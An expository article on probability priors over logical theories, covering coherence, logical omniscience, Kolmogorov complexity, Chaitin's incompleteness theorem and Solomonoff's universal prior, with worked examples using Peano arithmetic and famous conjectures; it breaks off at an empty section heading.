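# Algorithmic information theory and priors over logical theories

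## What does it mean to give a logical theory a probability?

A prior over logical theories is a rule that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language before anyone has proved or refuted it. Mathematicians informally hold such graded beliefs when they call an unproved conjecture likely or doubtful, and a partial result can change their confidence in it. A prior over theories is an attempt to make these beliefs exact. Several of the best-studied priors come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded the field in the 1960s.

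Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, trace the wish to combine logic with probability to Bernoulli and George Boole. They trace the practice of assigning probabilities directly to logical sentences back through the logicians Jerzy Łoś and Haim Gaifman. Textbook probability assigns numbers to events, such as a die landing on six, whereas Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, assigned them to the sentences of languages rich enough to express arithmetic.

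### Sentences, proofs and theories

A first-order language has variables, symbols for functions and for properties, an equality sign, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". The formula "x + 0 = x" has a free variable, so it is neither true nor false until x has a value. The formula "for all x, x + 0 = x" has no free variables, which makes it a sentence, and it is either true or false in any given structure, such as the natural numbers.

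A theory is a set of sentences, usually taken together with everything that follows from them. The running example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. These axioms describe zero, the successor of each number (the next number), addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of a number's successor whenever it holds of the number, then it holds of every number. PA has a separate induction axiom for each property expressible in its language, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can list them.

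A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A theory proves a sentence if some proof from its axioms ends with that sentence, and refutes a sentence if it proves the negation. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A model of a theory is a structure that satisfies its axioms. Every sentence a theory proves is true in all its models (the soundness theorem), and every sentence true in all its models has a proof (the completeness theorem).

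A computer can check proofs, so a program can list every theorem of PA by going through all possible proofs in turn. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, but no general procedure can recognise all the sentences that never will.

PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences. Kurt Gödel showed this in 1931 by giving every sentence and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. "No proof from PA ends in 0 = 1" then becomes a sentence of arithmetic that expresses the consistency of PA. PA does not prove this sentence if PA is consistent, and does not refute it if what PA proves about the ordinary numbers is true.

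### Completions as rows of bits

A completion of a theory is a consistent theory that extends it and decides every sentence of the language. Gödel numbering lets us list the sentences as S1, S2, S3 and so on. We can then write each completion as an infinite sequence of bits, where bit n is 1 if the completion contains Sn and 0 if it contains the negation of Sn.

Most rows of bits are not completions of any theory. A row with a 1 for A, a 1 for "A implies B" and a 0 for B breaks a law of logic, and a row with a 0 at any theorem of PA cannot be a completion of PA. PA still has as many completions as there are real numbers. Either the consistency sentence or its negation can be added to PA without contradiction, and Gödel's argument then applies to each enlarged theory, so there is always another choice to make. Exactly one completion consists of the sentences true of the ordinary natural numbers.

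### The rules of coherence

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), takes four rules, simplified from a set by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, as the test of whether a probability function P fits with logic:

- P(A) = 0 if A is refutable.
- P(A) = 1 if A is provable.
- If A logically implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

An assignment that obeys all four rules is coherent. Other familiar laws follow from these rules. Substituting "not A" for B in the last rule gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1, because "A or not A" is provable and gets 1, while "A and not A" is refutable and gets 0. If two sentences imply each other, applying the third rule in both directions gives them the same probability.

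Suppose that only two sentences, A and B, are in doubt, and that A implies B. Then there are three possible combinations, and we could assign a weight of 0.2 to both being true, 0.5 to only B being true, and 0.3 to neither being true. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the combinations in which it holds, so P(A) = 0.2 and P(B) = 0.7. Likewise, P(A or B) = 0.7 and P(A and B) = 0.2. P(A) + P(B) and P(A or B) + P(A and B) therefore both equal 0.9, as the fourth rule requires.

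The same holds for the full language, with completions in place of the three combinations. Every probability measure over completions yields a coherent assignment, in which P(S) is the chance that a randomly drawn completion contains S, and every coherent assignment comes from exactly one such measure. There are too many completions to list with a weight for each, so a measure is needed to give probabilities to sets of completions, such as all those that contain S. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states the theorem in terms of models, with P(S) as the probability that S is true in a random model, and credits it to Gaifman. The two versions agree because the sentences true in any one model form a completion, and every completion arises in this way.

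The probability of a theory is the measure of the set of completions that contain all of its sentences. For a theory with finitely many axioms, this is the probability of their conjunction. For a theory with infinitely many, such as PA, it is the limit of the probabilities of the first axiom, the first two together, the first three together, and so on. That limit can be zero even when no finite stage is. If infinitely many axioms each had probability one half, independently of one another, the first n would together have probability 1/2^n, and the whole theory would have probability zero. A reasoner who started from such an assignment could never come to accept the theory by conditioning on it, because that would require dividing by zero. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore include a separate requirement on good reasoning, that every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list should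 have a probability above zero. They credit Demski with the first formal statement of it.

### Undecided sentences and undiscovered proofs

A reasoner with coherent beliefs who gives every axiom of PA probability 1 can still doubt whether PA is consistent, because some completions of PA contain the consistency sentence and others contain its negation. Yuan describes this as uncertainty about which of the many models of PA is the "true" natural numbers. If the reasoner comes to believe that PA is consistent, conditioning on that belief removes the models in which the consistency sentence is false.

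We can also be uncertain about sentences that the axioms settle. Let D be the sentence "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7". Yuan notes that nobody has the computing resources to find this digit, and the natural response is to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. But the digit is the output of a finite, deterministic computation, and a proof from PA can follow that computation step by step, so PA either proves or refutes D. A coherent reasoner who accepts PA must therefore give the correct digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0, even without computing it.

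Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with the 87,653rd digit. If it is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so by the third rule the claim about the digit must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". The implication holds simply because its conclusion is already a theorem, but that is enough for the rule to apply.

Philosophers call this feature of coherent beliefs logical omniscience. It excludes doubt about what follows from things one already accepts, which they call logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates omniscience with Alexei, who plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game will respond when he presses given buttons. A human player who knew every line of the program could still be surprised by what it did.

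The best-known argument for coherence, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that someone with incoherent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Applied to mathematics, this standard is too strict. Someone who gives D a probability of 1/10 will pay ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if D is true. A bookie who has computed the digit and found that D is false can sell that ticket at a guaranteed profit. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the philosopher Ellery Eells had already noticed this problem, which arises whenever the bookie knows even one relevant logical fact that the bettor doesn't. By this standard 1/10 is a mistake, even though nobody who hasn't computed the digit has grounds for a better number.

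Real people are incoherent in messier ways than this. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Gaifman gives the example of Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century scholar who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that it is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Mersenne's mistaken belief, combined with his other beliefs about multiplication and primes, logically implied that 0 = 1. Because everything follows from a contradiction, the rules of coherence cannot sensibly describe his state of mind, yet he continued to reason well about numbers.

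Gaifman's remedy, as Demski summarises it, is to define probabilities only on a finite set of sentences and to require consistency only along chains of deduction that stay inside the set. If A, "A implies B" and B are all in the set, the reasoner has to respect the step from the first two to the third. If every proof of B passes through some sentence outside the set, B may keep an intermediate probability. Mersenne's error is therefore tolerable as long as the multiplication that exposes it lies outside the set. A probability of 1/10 for a digit of π is tolerable in the same way, but this local consistency also allows many other values. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar complaint about proposals, such as Ian Hacking's, that suspend the third rule until someone has proved the implication. They object that these proposals do not settle what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

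### Goldbach's conjecture and twin primes

The digit of π is a simple case because a finite computation settles it. Most famous conjectures make a claim about infinitely many numbers, and logicians classify them by their quantifiers.

A Π1 sentence has the form "for all x, a checkable property holds". One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A finite search can check this for any particular even number. The conjecture remained unproved in September 2026, but 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported a computer-checked proof of a weaker statement by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The weaker statement is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Goldbach's conjecture implies this because each prime has one prime factor.

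A Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y such that a checkable property holds". An example is the twin prime conjecture, which is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, or equivalently that for every x there is a larger prime y such that y + 2 is also prime. Here too, mathematicians have proved weaker statements. Song and Yue (2026), in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, recount how Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart, and how others lowered the bound to 600 and then 246. By September 2026 the statistician Su Weijie, working with an AI model, had lowered it to 186. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture itself was still a long way off.

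The difference in form matters for evidence. A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample that PA can verify, so PA can refute every false Π1 sentence. So if PA leaves Goldbach's conjecture undecided, the conjecture is true of the ordinary numbers. This inference doesn't work for the twin prime conjecture. A single pair does not confirm that conjecture, and if it is false, there is a last pair, but checking finitely many numbers cannot show that no other pair follows.

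Garrabrant and colleagues ask how much Zhang's theorem that some fixed gap between primes occurs infinitely often should raise one's confidence in the twin prime conjecture. Suppose a mathematician gave the conjecture a probability of 0.90 and the theorem 0.95 before it was proved. The conjecture implies the theorem, so by Bayes' theorem the mathematician should respond to the proof by raising the conjecture's probability to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. But a coherent reasoner whose axioms suffice for Zhang's proof already gave the theorem probability 1, so learning it leaves the conjecture's probability unchanged.

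### Choosing where to start

Coherence remains useful as a target. A limited reasoner can start with rough probabilities and correct them as proofs come in, so that they approach a coherent assignment over time. Demski's proposed approximation treats a sentence whose proof is too long to find in the time available like one that has no proof, giving it a probability that depends on how well it fits the evidence so far. The approximation never finishes, since no coherent assignment that gives PA probability 1 is computable. At any stage, what a reasoner believes about an unproved sentence depends heavily on which coherent assignment it is approaching.

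Many probability assignments satisfy the four rules, which do little to determine which one to start from. An assignment that puts all its weight on one arbitrary completion is coherent, but it gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, and conditioning on new evidence can never change those probabilities. It is also coherent to give the axioms of PA probability 1 and the sentence that PA is inconsistent probability 0.99. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed further criteria for a good prior and proved that some assignments meet all of them. They also determined when beliefs about finitely many sentences extend to suitable probabilities over all sentences, and looked for the least dogmatic or least biased ways to extend them. One approach from algorithmic information theory is to give higher probability to theories with short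 descriptions.

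## How does Kolmogorov complexity measure the simplicity of a theory?

Preferring theories with short descriptions requires a definition of "description". Ordinary English is unsuitable because it allows contradictory descriptions, such as "the first bit string that no description shorter than 1,000 bits picks out". In *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008) show that a similar phrase takes only 742 bits in the standard seven-bit code for English text. That phrase would therefore describe, in 742 bits, a string that has no description shorter than 1,000 bits, a contradiction known as Berry's paradox. Kolmogorov avoided it by counting only computer programs as descriptions, where a program describes whatever it outputs.

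### Programs that mark their own end

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program, which is a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine output x and stop.

The programs must be self-delimiting, which means the machine can detect where a program ends from the program alone. No program can then be the beginning of a longer one, and a set of strings with this property is called prefix-free. Telephone numbers are prefix-free too, so if 112 is a complete number, no other number can start with 112.

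Making a string self-delimiting costs little. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, doubles every bit and adds 01 as an end mark, so that 101 becomes 11001101. The machine reads the bits in pairs and stops at the first pair that differs. For long strings it is cheaper to leave the string alone and put its length in front. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 bits in binary, and the number 20 takes five. Doubling those five bits and adding the end mark gives 12 bits, so a prefix of 12 + 20 = 32 bits is enough to announce a string of a million bits. For a string of n bits, this method gives

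K(x) ≤ n + log n + 2 log log n + a constant,

with logarithms to base 2.

### Changing the machine

K depends on the choice of machine, but only up to a point. Let U be the fixed universal machine and V any other machine with self-delimiting programs. The definition of universality in *Information vs Dimension* (2024) requires that some string v turns U into V: when U reads v followed by a program p, it outputs whatever V outputs on p. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then v followed by p is a program for x on U. It follows that

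K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + (length of v).

The length of v is the same for every x. If V is also universal, the argument works in the other direction too, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant. This is the invariance theorem. Shen compares the construction to a self-extracting archive, which contains both a compressed file and the program that unpacks it.

The theorem fails for a looser notion of universality. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a machine that runs a program only if it is written twice in a row. This machine can still compute everything that is computable, but its shortest programs are twice as long as they would be without the repetition, so no constant bounds the difference.

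Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by different reasonable machines to differ by only hundreds of bits. He concluded, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff recount, that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is for practical purposes a definite number. The axioms of a theory are far shorter than a novel, so a few hundred bits matter a great deal for them. If a prior gives each object the weight 2^−K, a 300-bit shift in K can change the weight by a factor of 2^300. If the complexities given by two machines differ by at most c bits for any object, the machines are sure to rank two theories in the same order only when the theories' complexities differ by more than 2c bits.

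### Why most strings have no short description

Suppose the machine's input is an endless series of coin flips. A program of length L appears at the start of the series with probability 2^−L. Two different programs cannot both appear at the start, because neither is the beginning of the other, so the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. Each string x has its own shortest program, of length K(x), so the weights 2^−K(x), summed over all strings, also total at most 1.

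Weights of 2^−n, based on a string's plain length of n bits, cannot serve as probabilities. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each length adds 1 to the total, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. The self-delimiting requirement lets the weights 2^−K serve as probabilities, and the universal prior depends on this requirement. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes that prior as biased towards simple hypotheses.

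The inequality also limits how many strings can be simple. If a program at least k bits shorter than an n-bit string x can produce x, then K(x) ≤ n − k, so x has a weight of at least 2^−(n−k). The weights of all strings sum to at most 1, and strings of other lengths take up some of that total, so fewer than 2^(n−k) strings of n bits can be this simple. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2^k of them can be compressed by k bits or more.

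### A million zeros, digits and coin flips

A program that prints a million zeros can start with a routine that reads a number and prints that many zeros, and end with the number one million. The routine has a fixed length, and the number takes 32 bits in the self-delimiting code above, so the complexity of the string is at most a constant plus 32.

The first million decimal digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to store directly. But a routine of fixed length can compute as many digits as we like, and specifying the number of digits takes only 32 bits. Ordinary compression programs would not find this short description. Vitányi argues that a good compressor comes close to the true complexity of natural data only on the assumption that the data contain no complicated mathematical constructs such as π.

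The same routine can output the first 10^100 digits as part of a program 353 bits longer than the routine itself, although nobody will ever run it to the end. K depends on a program's length but not its running time, so a low complexity doesn't help someone who is uncertain about the 10^100th digit.

By contrast, the shortest description of a million coin flips is almost always, in effect, the string of results itself. The counting bound with k = 20 implies that the chance of getting a string with K(x) ≤ 999,980 is less than one in a million. K(x) also never exceeds 1,000,032 plus a constant, because a program can always specify the string's length and then copy out the string.

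### Approaching K from above

A program can approximate K(x) by running all short programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has output x so far. The estimate starts at the length of a program that prints x verbatim, falls whenever a shorter program outputs x, and eventually reaches K(x). We can't tell when it has reached K(x), because a shorter program that is still running might yet output x. Vitányi shows that no computable rule can determine how long to wait for a given accuracy. However many steps such a rule allows, the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings. K is therefore approximable, meaning that it is computable in the limit but with no known bound on the error at any step.

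No program computes K exactly. If one did, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and outputs the first string x with K(x) > m. This second program consists of a fixed part and the number m, so its length is about log m + 2 log log m plus a constant. For large m that is less than m, so the program outputs a string that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction.

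As Shen points out, the argument also rules out computing arbitrarily large lower bounds on K. If a program assigns to each string x a number that is never greater than K(x), those numbers must all stay below some fixed bound. Otherwise the second program could use them in place of K. A simple string can eventually be shown to be simple by finding a short program for it, but no method can certify arbitrarily high complexity.

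### From strings to theories

Chaitin extended the measure to theories by considering programs that never stop. According to Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, he defined the complexity of a set of sentences as the length of the shortest program that lists exactly those sentences. The invariance theorem also holds for this definition.

Peano arithmetic (PA) has low complexity because a short program can print its few basic axioms and then go through all formulas in order, printing the induction axiom for each. The choice of axioms for a theory also matters little. A fixed-length routine that searches for proofs can turn any list of axioms into a list of theorems, so the set of theorems is at most a constant more complex than the simplest set of axioms.

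Completions of PA behave differently, since no program lists any of them. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) makes an observation that leads to a short proof. For each string x, PA proves a specific upper bound on K(x). A completion T decides every sentence, so it contains "K(x) = h" for exactly one number h. This number may be wrong, since T can contain false sentences about numbers, but it is never too high. If a program shorter than h outputs x, PA can verify that run step by step, so T would contradict itself by containing "K(x) = h".

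The numbers h also grow without limit. PA proves the Kraft inequality, so the inequality holds in T, and at most 2^m strings can have h ≤ m. Suppose a program lists T. We could then compute h for any string by waiting for the right sentence to appear, which would give us a computable, unbounded lower bound on K. The previous argument showed that no such bound exists, so no program lists T.

The shortest-program measure can compare Peano arithmetic (PA) with other theories whose axioms a program can list, but it assigns no finite value to any completion of PA.

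### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

The sentence "K(x) > c" means that no program of c bits or fewer outputs x. It is a Π1 sentence because we can check whether any given program outputs x within any given number of steps. Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that a theory can prove such sentences only for small values of c.

Let T be a consistent theory whose theorems a program can list and that is strong enough to verify finite computations, such as PA. For any number c, consider a program that searches through the proofs of T until it finds a proof of "K(x) > c" for some string x, then outputs x. The program consists of the number c and a fixed part, which includes the routine for listing T's theorems. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, for example, we can choose c = 11,000. The self-delimiting code for 11,000 takes 24 bits, so the whole program takes 10,024 bits, which is less than c.

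Suppose the search succeeds and the program outputs x. Then a program shorter than c bits outputs x, so "K(x) ≤ c" is true. Tracing the computation gives a proof of this in T, so T proves both "K(x) ≤ c" and "K(x) > c" and is inconsistent. Since T is consistent, the search never succeeds. T therefore cannot prove "K(x) > c" for any x. The same holds for every number larger than c, since "K(x) > 12,000" implies "K(x) > 11,000". Yet at most 2^c strings have complexity c or less, by the Kraft inequality, so "K(x) > c" is true of all but finitely many strings.

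Shen roughly estimates that the constant is at most 100,000 for formal arithmetic or set theory and most natural choices of machine. A million coin flips will almost certainly produce a string whose complexity is above 100,000, but neither theory can prove that the string is that complex.

PA cannot prove the sentence "K(x) > 999,980", but we can attach a well-founded probability to it. If x is the result of a million coin flips, the chance before the flips that the sentence will be true is greater than 1 − 2^−20. A prior over theories ought to let a reasoner be confident of such a sentence.

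### Complexity statements as new axioms

If we are practically certain that "K(x) > 999,980" is true, we could add it to PA as an axiom. Shen (2011) asked in *Are Random Axioms Useful?* whether theories extended this way prove anything interesting, and Bienvenu and colleagues developed the answer. They work mainly with plain complexity, which drops the self-delimiting requirement and differs from K by a term of order log n, but they note that these results also hold for K.

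If we add such random axioms to PA and keep the sum of their chances of being false within a limit fixed in advance, the chance that the resulting theory contains any false sentence also stays within that limit. By Chaitin's theorem, this theory is stronger than PA, but the new axioms almost never help prove a sentence chosen beforehand.

Shen shows why with a single random axiom. Suppose that, for more than one in 2^20 of the million-bit strings x, adding the axiom "K(x) > 999,980" to PA would let us prove some sentence F. For each of these strings, PA then proves that the axiom implies F. PA also proves the counting bound, so it proves that the axiom holds for at least one of these strings. PA therefore proves F without any added axiom. If PA does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, for example, the chance that a random axiom of this kind will yield a proof of it is less than one in a million.

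The proof of F that avoids coin flips has to combine a separate argument for each of more than 2^999,980 strings. Bienvenu and colleagues give evidence that no general method for removing randomness from proofs can avoid a large increase in length. They allow a more general kind of random axiom, such as the claim that two polynomials are identical if they agree at one randomly chosen point. This claim is true for most points, and it can replace a long proof that the polynomials are identical. If an ordinary proof could always replace a randomised one with only a polynomial increase in length, then two classes of computational problem, NP and PSPACE, would be the same. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a short certificate for a "yes" answer, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

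Adding every true sentence of the form "K(x) > n" has a far greater effect, because PA then proves every true Π1 sentence. To see why, let B be the number of steps the downward approximation to K needs to reach the true value for every N-bit string. Any program shorter than N bits by more than a few multiples of log N must either halt within B steps or run forever. If one halted later, we could run the approximation for as many steps as the program took and learn the true complexity of every N-bit string. We could then output a string with complexity at least N from a description shorter than N bits, which is a contradiction.

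With the extra axioms, PA can prove the value of B. It can then prove that any short program still running after B steps never stops. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program that searches for a counterexample never stops, and PA with these axioms proves this. It still cannot prove some true Π2 sentences, and no program can list the axioms.

One axiom for each string length is enough to give PA this extra power, without the whole table of complexities. For each length n, let r be the first n-bit string, in dictionary order, whose complexity is at least n. Bienvenu and colleagues show that the single axiom "K(r) ≥ n" lets PA prove every true Π1 sentence whose own complexity is at most n minus a constant. The choice of string matters, because for any sentence that PA does not prove, they can add incompressibility axioms for most strings of every length and still leave that sentence unproved.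 The exact bound matters too. If we weaken the axiom for each r to "K(r) ≥ n − c log n", for a suitable constant c, PA with all of these axioms still fails to prove some true Π1 sentence.

### Complexity and the strength of a theory

Chaitin also showed that the limit in his theorem is at most the complexity of the theory plus a constant that is the same for all theories. He took this to mean that complexity in some way measures a theory's power. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report objections from Michiel van Lambalgen, Don Fallis and Panu Raatikainen. Raatikainen mainly objects that the limit depends heavily on the machine, since for any given theory one can choose a machine that makes the limit zero or as large as one likes.

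Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion, arguing that such machines are very unnatural and that the same trick would make the complexity of *War and Peace* zero. They also cite *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (Calude and Jürgensen, 2005), which shows that, for a class of sentences similar to Chaitin's, the probability that a sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that it is true stays above a fixed positive number.

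These replies support treating complexity as a meaningful quantity, but complexity still does not measure a theory's strength. Suppose one theory adds to PA the axiom "K(x) > 999,980", where x is a string of a million random coin flips, and another adds "K(r) ≥ 1,000,000", where r is the first million-bit string for which this is true. By Chaitin's bound, each theory has a complexity of about a million bits, give or take a constant. The second proves every true Π1 sentence of complexity up to about a million, whereas the first almost certainly proves no sentence of interest that PA doesn't. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, yet its complexity is very low because a short program can list all sentences.

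By Chaitin's bound, a true theory that proves high complexity for some string must itself be complex. Within that limit, K measures how many bits it takes to specify a theory, and a few bits can greatly change what the theory proves. Adding PA's consistency sentence as an axiom lengthens the program by only a small, fixed amount. Adding the sentence's negation instead lengthens it by almost the same amount, so a prior based only on complexity gives the two extended theories similar weights.

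## What is a universal prior, and what does it guarantee?

The weights 2^−K(x) form a prior that favours simple strings. Solomonoff obtained a similar prior by feeding coin flips to a universal machine as its program and using each output's probability as its prior. This approach also works for predicting infinite sequences. If some program generates the data, the total prediction error is provably finite, with a bound set by the program's length.

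### Coin flips as programs

Let U be the fixed universal machine with self-delimiting programs. The discrete universal prior m(x) is the probability that U outputs x and stops when fair coin flips supply its input. A given program of L bits turns up with probability 2^−L, so

m(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p) over all programs p that output x.

If the three shortest programs for x have 10, 12 and 12 bits, they contribute 1/1,024 + 1/4,096 + 1/4,096, or about 0.0015, to m(x), and longer programs add to this. The values of m total less than 1 because U runs forever on some sequences of coin flips. This makes m a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1.

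Leonid Levin's coding theorem shows that the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) equals −log m(x), up to a constant that is the same for every x. One half is immediate, since m(x) is at least the 2^−K(x) contributed by the shortest program for x. The other half means that a string with many long programs must also have a short one. If 2^50 programs of 100 bits output x, they give it a combined weight of 2^−50, so x must have a program of about 50 bits.

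The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) builds a code that contains these short programs. We run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of the weight found for each string. Whenever the total for x passes 2^−k for a new k, we reserve an interval of length 2^−(k+1) between 0 and 1 for x. The intervals reserved for x add up to less than m(x), so there is room for every string. Each interval contains all the numbers whose binary expansions start with certain bits, and those bits become a codeword for x. The shortest codeword for x has at most −log m(x) + 4 bits, and U needs only a fixed routine to decode it.

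Short programs also account for most of the probability. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), if a program chosen by coin flips outputs x, the chance that it is at least k bits longer than the shortest program for x is at most a constant times 2^−k.

### Sequences and silent programs

Prediction requires a prior on sequences that keep growing. A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output from left to right, never erases its output, and may run forever. M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine begins with x when coin flips supply its input. After seeing x, we assign probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

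With an ordinary probability measure, the chance that a sequence begins with x equals the chance that it begins with x0 plus the chance that it begins with x1. M is only a semimeasure, because for M the sum is smaller. Some programs output x and then nothing more, and we cannot remove them in advance, since no general procedure distinguishes them from programs that are slow to produce the next bit.

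Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show that the universal prior M gives some probability to the output stopping after any given string. If a program's output begins with an n-bit string x, a fixed routine placed in front of the program can read n and cut off the output after n bits. This adds K(n) bits plus a constant to the program's length, so programs that stop at x contribute at least a share c × 2^−K(n) of M(x), for some constant c > 0. For a million-bit string, this share is at least about 2^−32, up to a constant factor.

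One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts this because if bits can represent everything we want to predict, they could represent the ending too. We can instead rescale the two predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, but the rescaled predictions are less computable.

Without rescaling, a program can approximate M(x) from below, much as it can approximate K from above. It runs all inputs in parallel and adds 2^−(length of p) whenever it finds a new input p that produces x, without counting extensions of p again. A program can also approximate the rescaled values and M's predictions, but not from one side only. Each prediction is estimated by a ratio of two rising estimates, and that ratio can rise or fall.

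### A mixture of every such semimeasure

Every input that makes the universal monotone machine produce output has two parts. The first is a self-delimiting code c_i for some monotone machine T_i, and the second is an input for T_i. Wood and colleagues group the terms of M(x) by their first part, which gives

M(x) = the sum over i of 2^−(length of c_i) × P_i(x),

where P_i(x) is the probability that T_i's output begins with x when its own input is coin flips. A machine that copies its input to its output gives the probabilities of a fair coin. One that ignores its input and prints the binary digits of π gives probability 1 to those digits. Apart from a technicality about the empty string, every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below comes from some T_i. M is therefore a weighted mixture of all of them, and the weights total at most 1 by the Kraft inequality.

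Dominance follows in one line. No term in the sum is negative, so if we drop all but one, we get

M(x) ≥ 2^−(length of c_i) × P_i(x), for every x.

If c_i has 100 bits, M(x) is never less than 2^−100 times P_i(x), however long x is.

We can also give each semimeasure the weight 2^−K, where K is the complexity of its position in a computable list. The resulting mixture equals M up to a constant factor, because each is a semimeasure of this kind and therefore appears in the other's sum. Hutter (2006) shows in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that no other reasonable choice of weights gives much better prediction bounds. Any weights that a short program can approximate from below exceed 2^−K by at most a constant factor.

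Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* instead defines the weight of a hypothesis as the chance that random bits begin with any of its codes. With these weights, the mixture formula is an exact equality, but the weights depend more on the machine than 2^−K does. Lang credits Cole Wyeth with the argument, which uses a universal machine that requires the code for each hypothesis to appear twice. On this machine, a weight of 2^−100 from a single code falls to about 2^−200. M changes only by a constant factor, because the new machine also has a code for the old one. The choice of machine can therefore affect a prior's weights on hypotheses far more than its probabilities for data, which is a reason for care when the hypotheses are theories.

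Solomonoff considered a mixture of computable probability measures alone. Hutter (2011) explains in *Universal Learning Theory* that no program can list exactly these measures, so we could not even approximate the mixture from below. Levin solved this by admitting semimeasures, which a program can list.

### The prediction bound

A standard way to score a prediction is by its log loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/4 costs two, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. When we add the losses on a sequence x, we multiply the probabilities inside the logarithm:

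M(first bit) × M(second bit, given the first) × ... = M(x).

The total loss on x is therefore −log M(x). Suppose a program of L bits generates the whole sequence. Coin flips produce that program with probability 2^−L, so M(x) is at least 2^−L for every initial stretch x, and the total loss never exceeds L bits.

If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, M's total loss is at most 100 bits. Each time M gives the actual next bit a probability below 1/2, the loss is more than one bit, so this can happen at most 99 times. Probabilities below 0.9 each add more than 0.152 bits of loss and can occur at most 657 times. Probabilities below 0.01 each add more than 6.6 bits and can occur at most 15 times.

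We can also see the bound by following the total weight of the programs that still agree with the data. This weight starts at no more than 1, and each prediction below 1/2 eliminates more than half of what remains. The true program always keeps its weight of 2^−100, so this can happen fewer than 100 times. We can't tell from the bound when these predictions will occur, and some may come after a long run of successes.

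If a 500-bit program computes the binary digits of π, M gives a probability below 1/2 to fewer than 500 of them. This bound covers all the digits, including those nobody will ever compute. M, like K, does not depend on running time, so a reasoner who had M would not be uncertain about these digits in the way a person is.

Dominance also gives a bound for random sources, such as a biased coin. Suppose the data come from a computable probability measure μ, and we predict with the mixture whose weights are 2^−K. The expected squared error of each prediction is at most the expected extra loss, in natural logarithms, from using the mixture's probabilities instead of the true ones. These extra losses add up to the expected logarithm of μ(x) divided by the mixture's value, and by dominance this ratio is at most 2^K(μ). Hutter therefore obtains

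expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2.

If K(μ) is 100, the total is at most about 69.3. An error of more than 0.1 in the probability of the next bit adds more than 0.01 to the total, so on average fewer than 7,000 such errors ever occur. The predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, though this still allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) constructed a universal semimeasure whose predictions fail to converge on a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness.

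In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that results like these solve the problem of formalising optimal induction. Sterkenburg accepts the theorems but questions what simplicity contributes to them. The proofs rely only on dominance, which holds for any mixture that gives each hypothesis a positive weight. A bias towards short programs affects only the size of the bound for each source.

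### What the bound assumes

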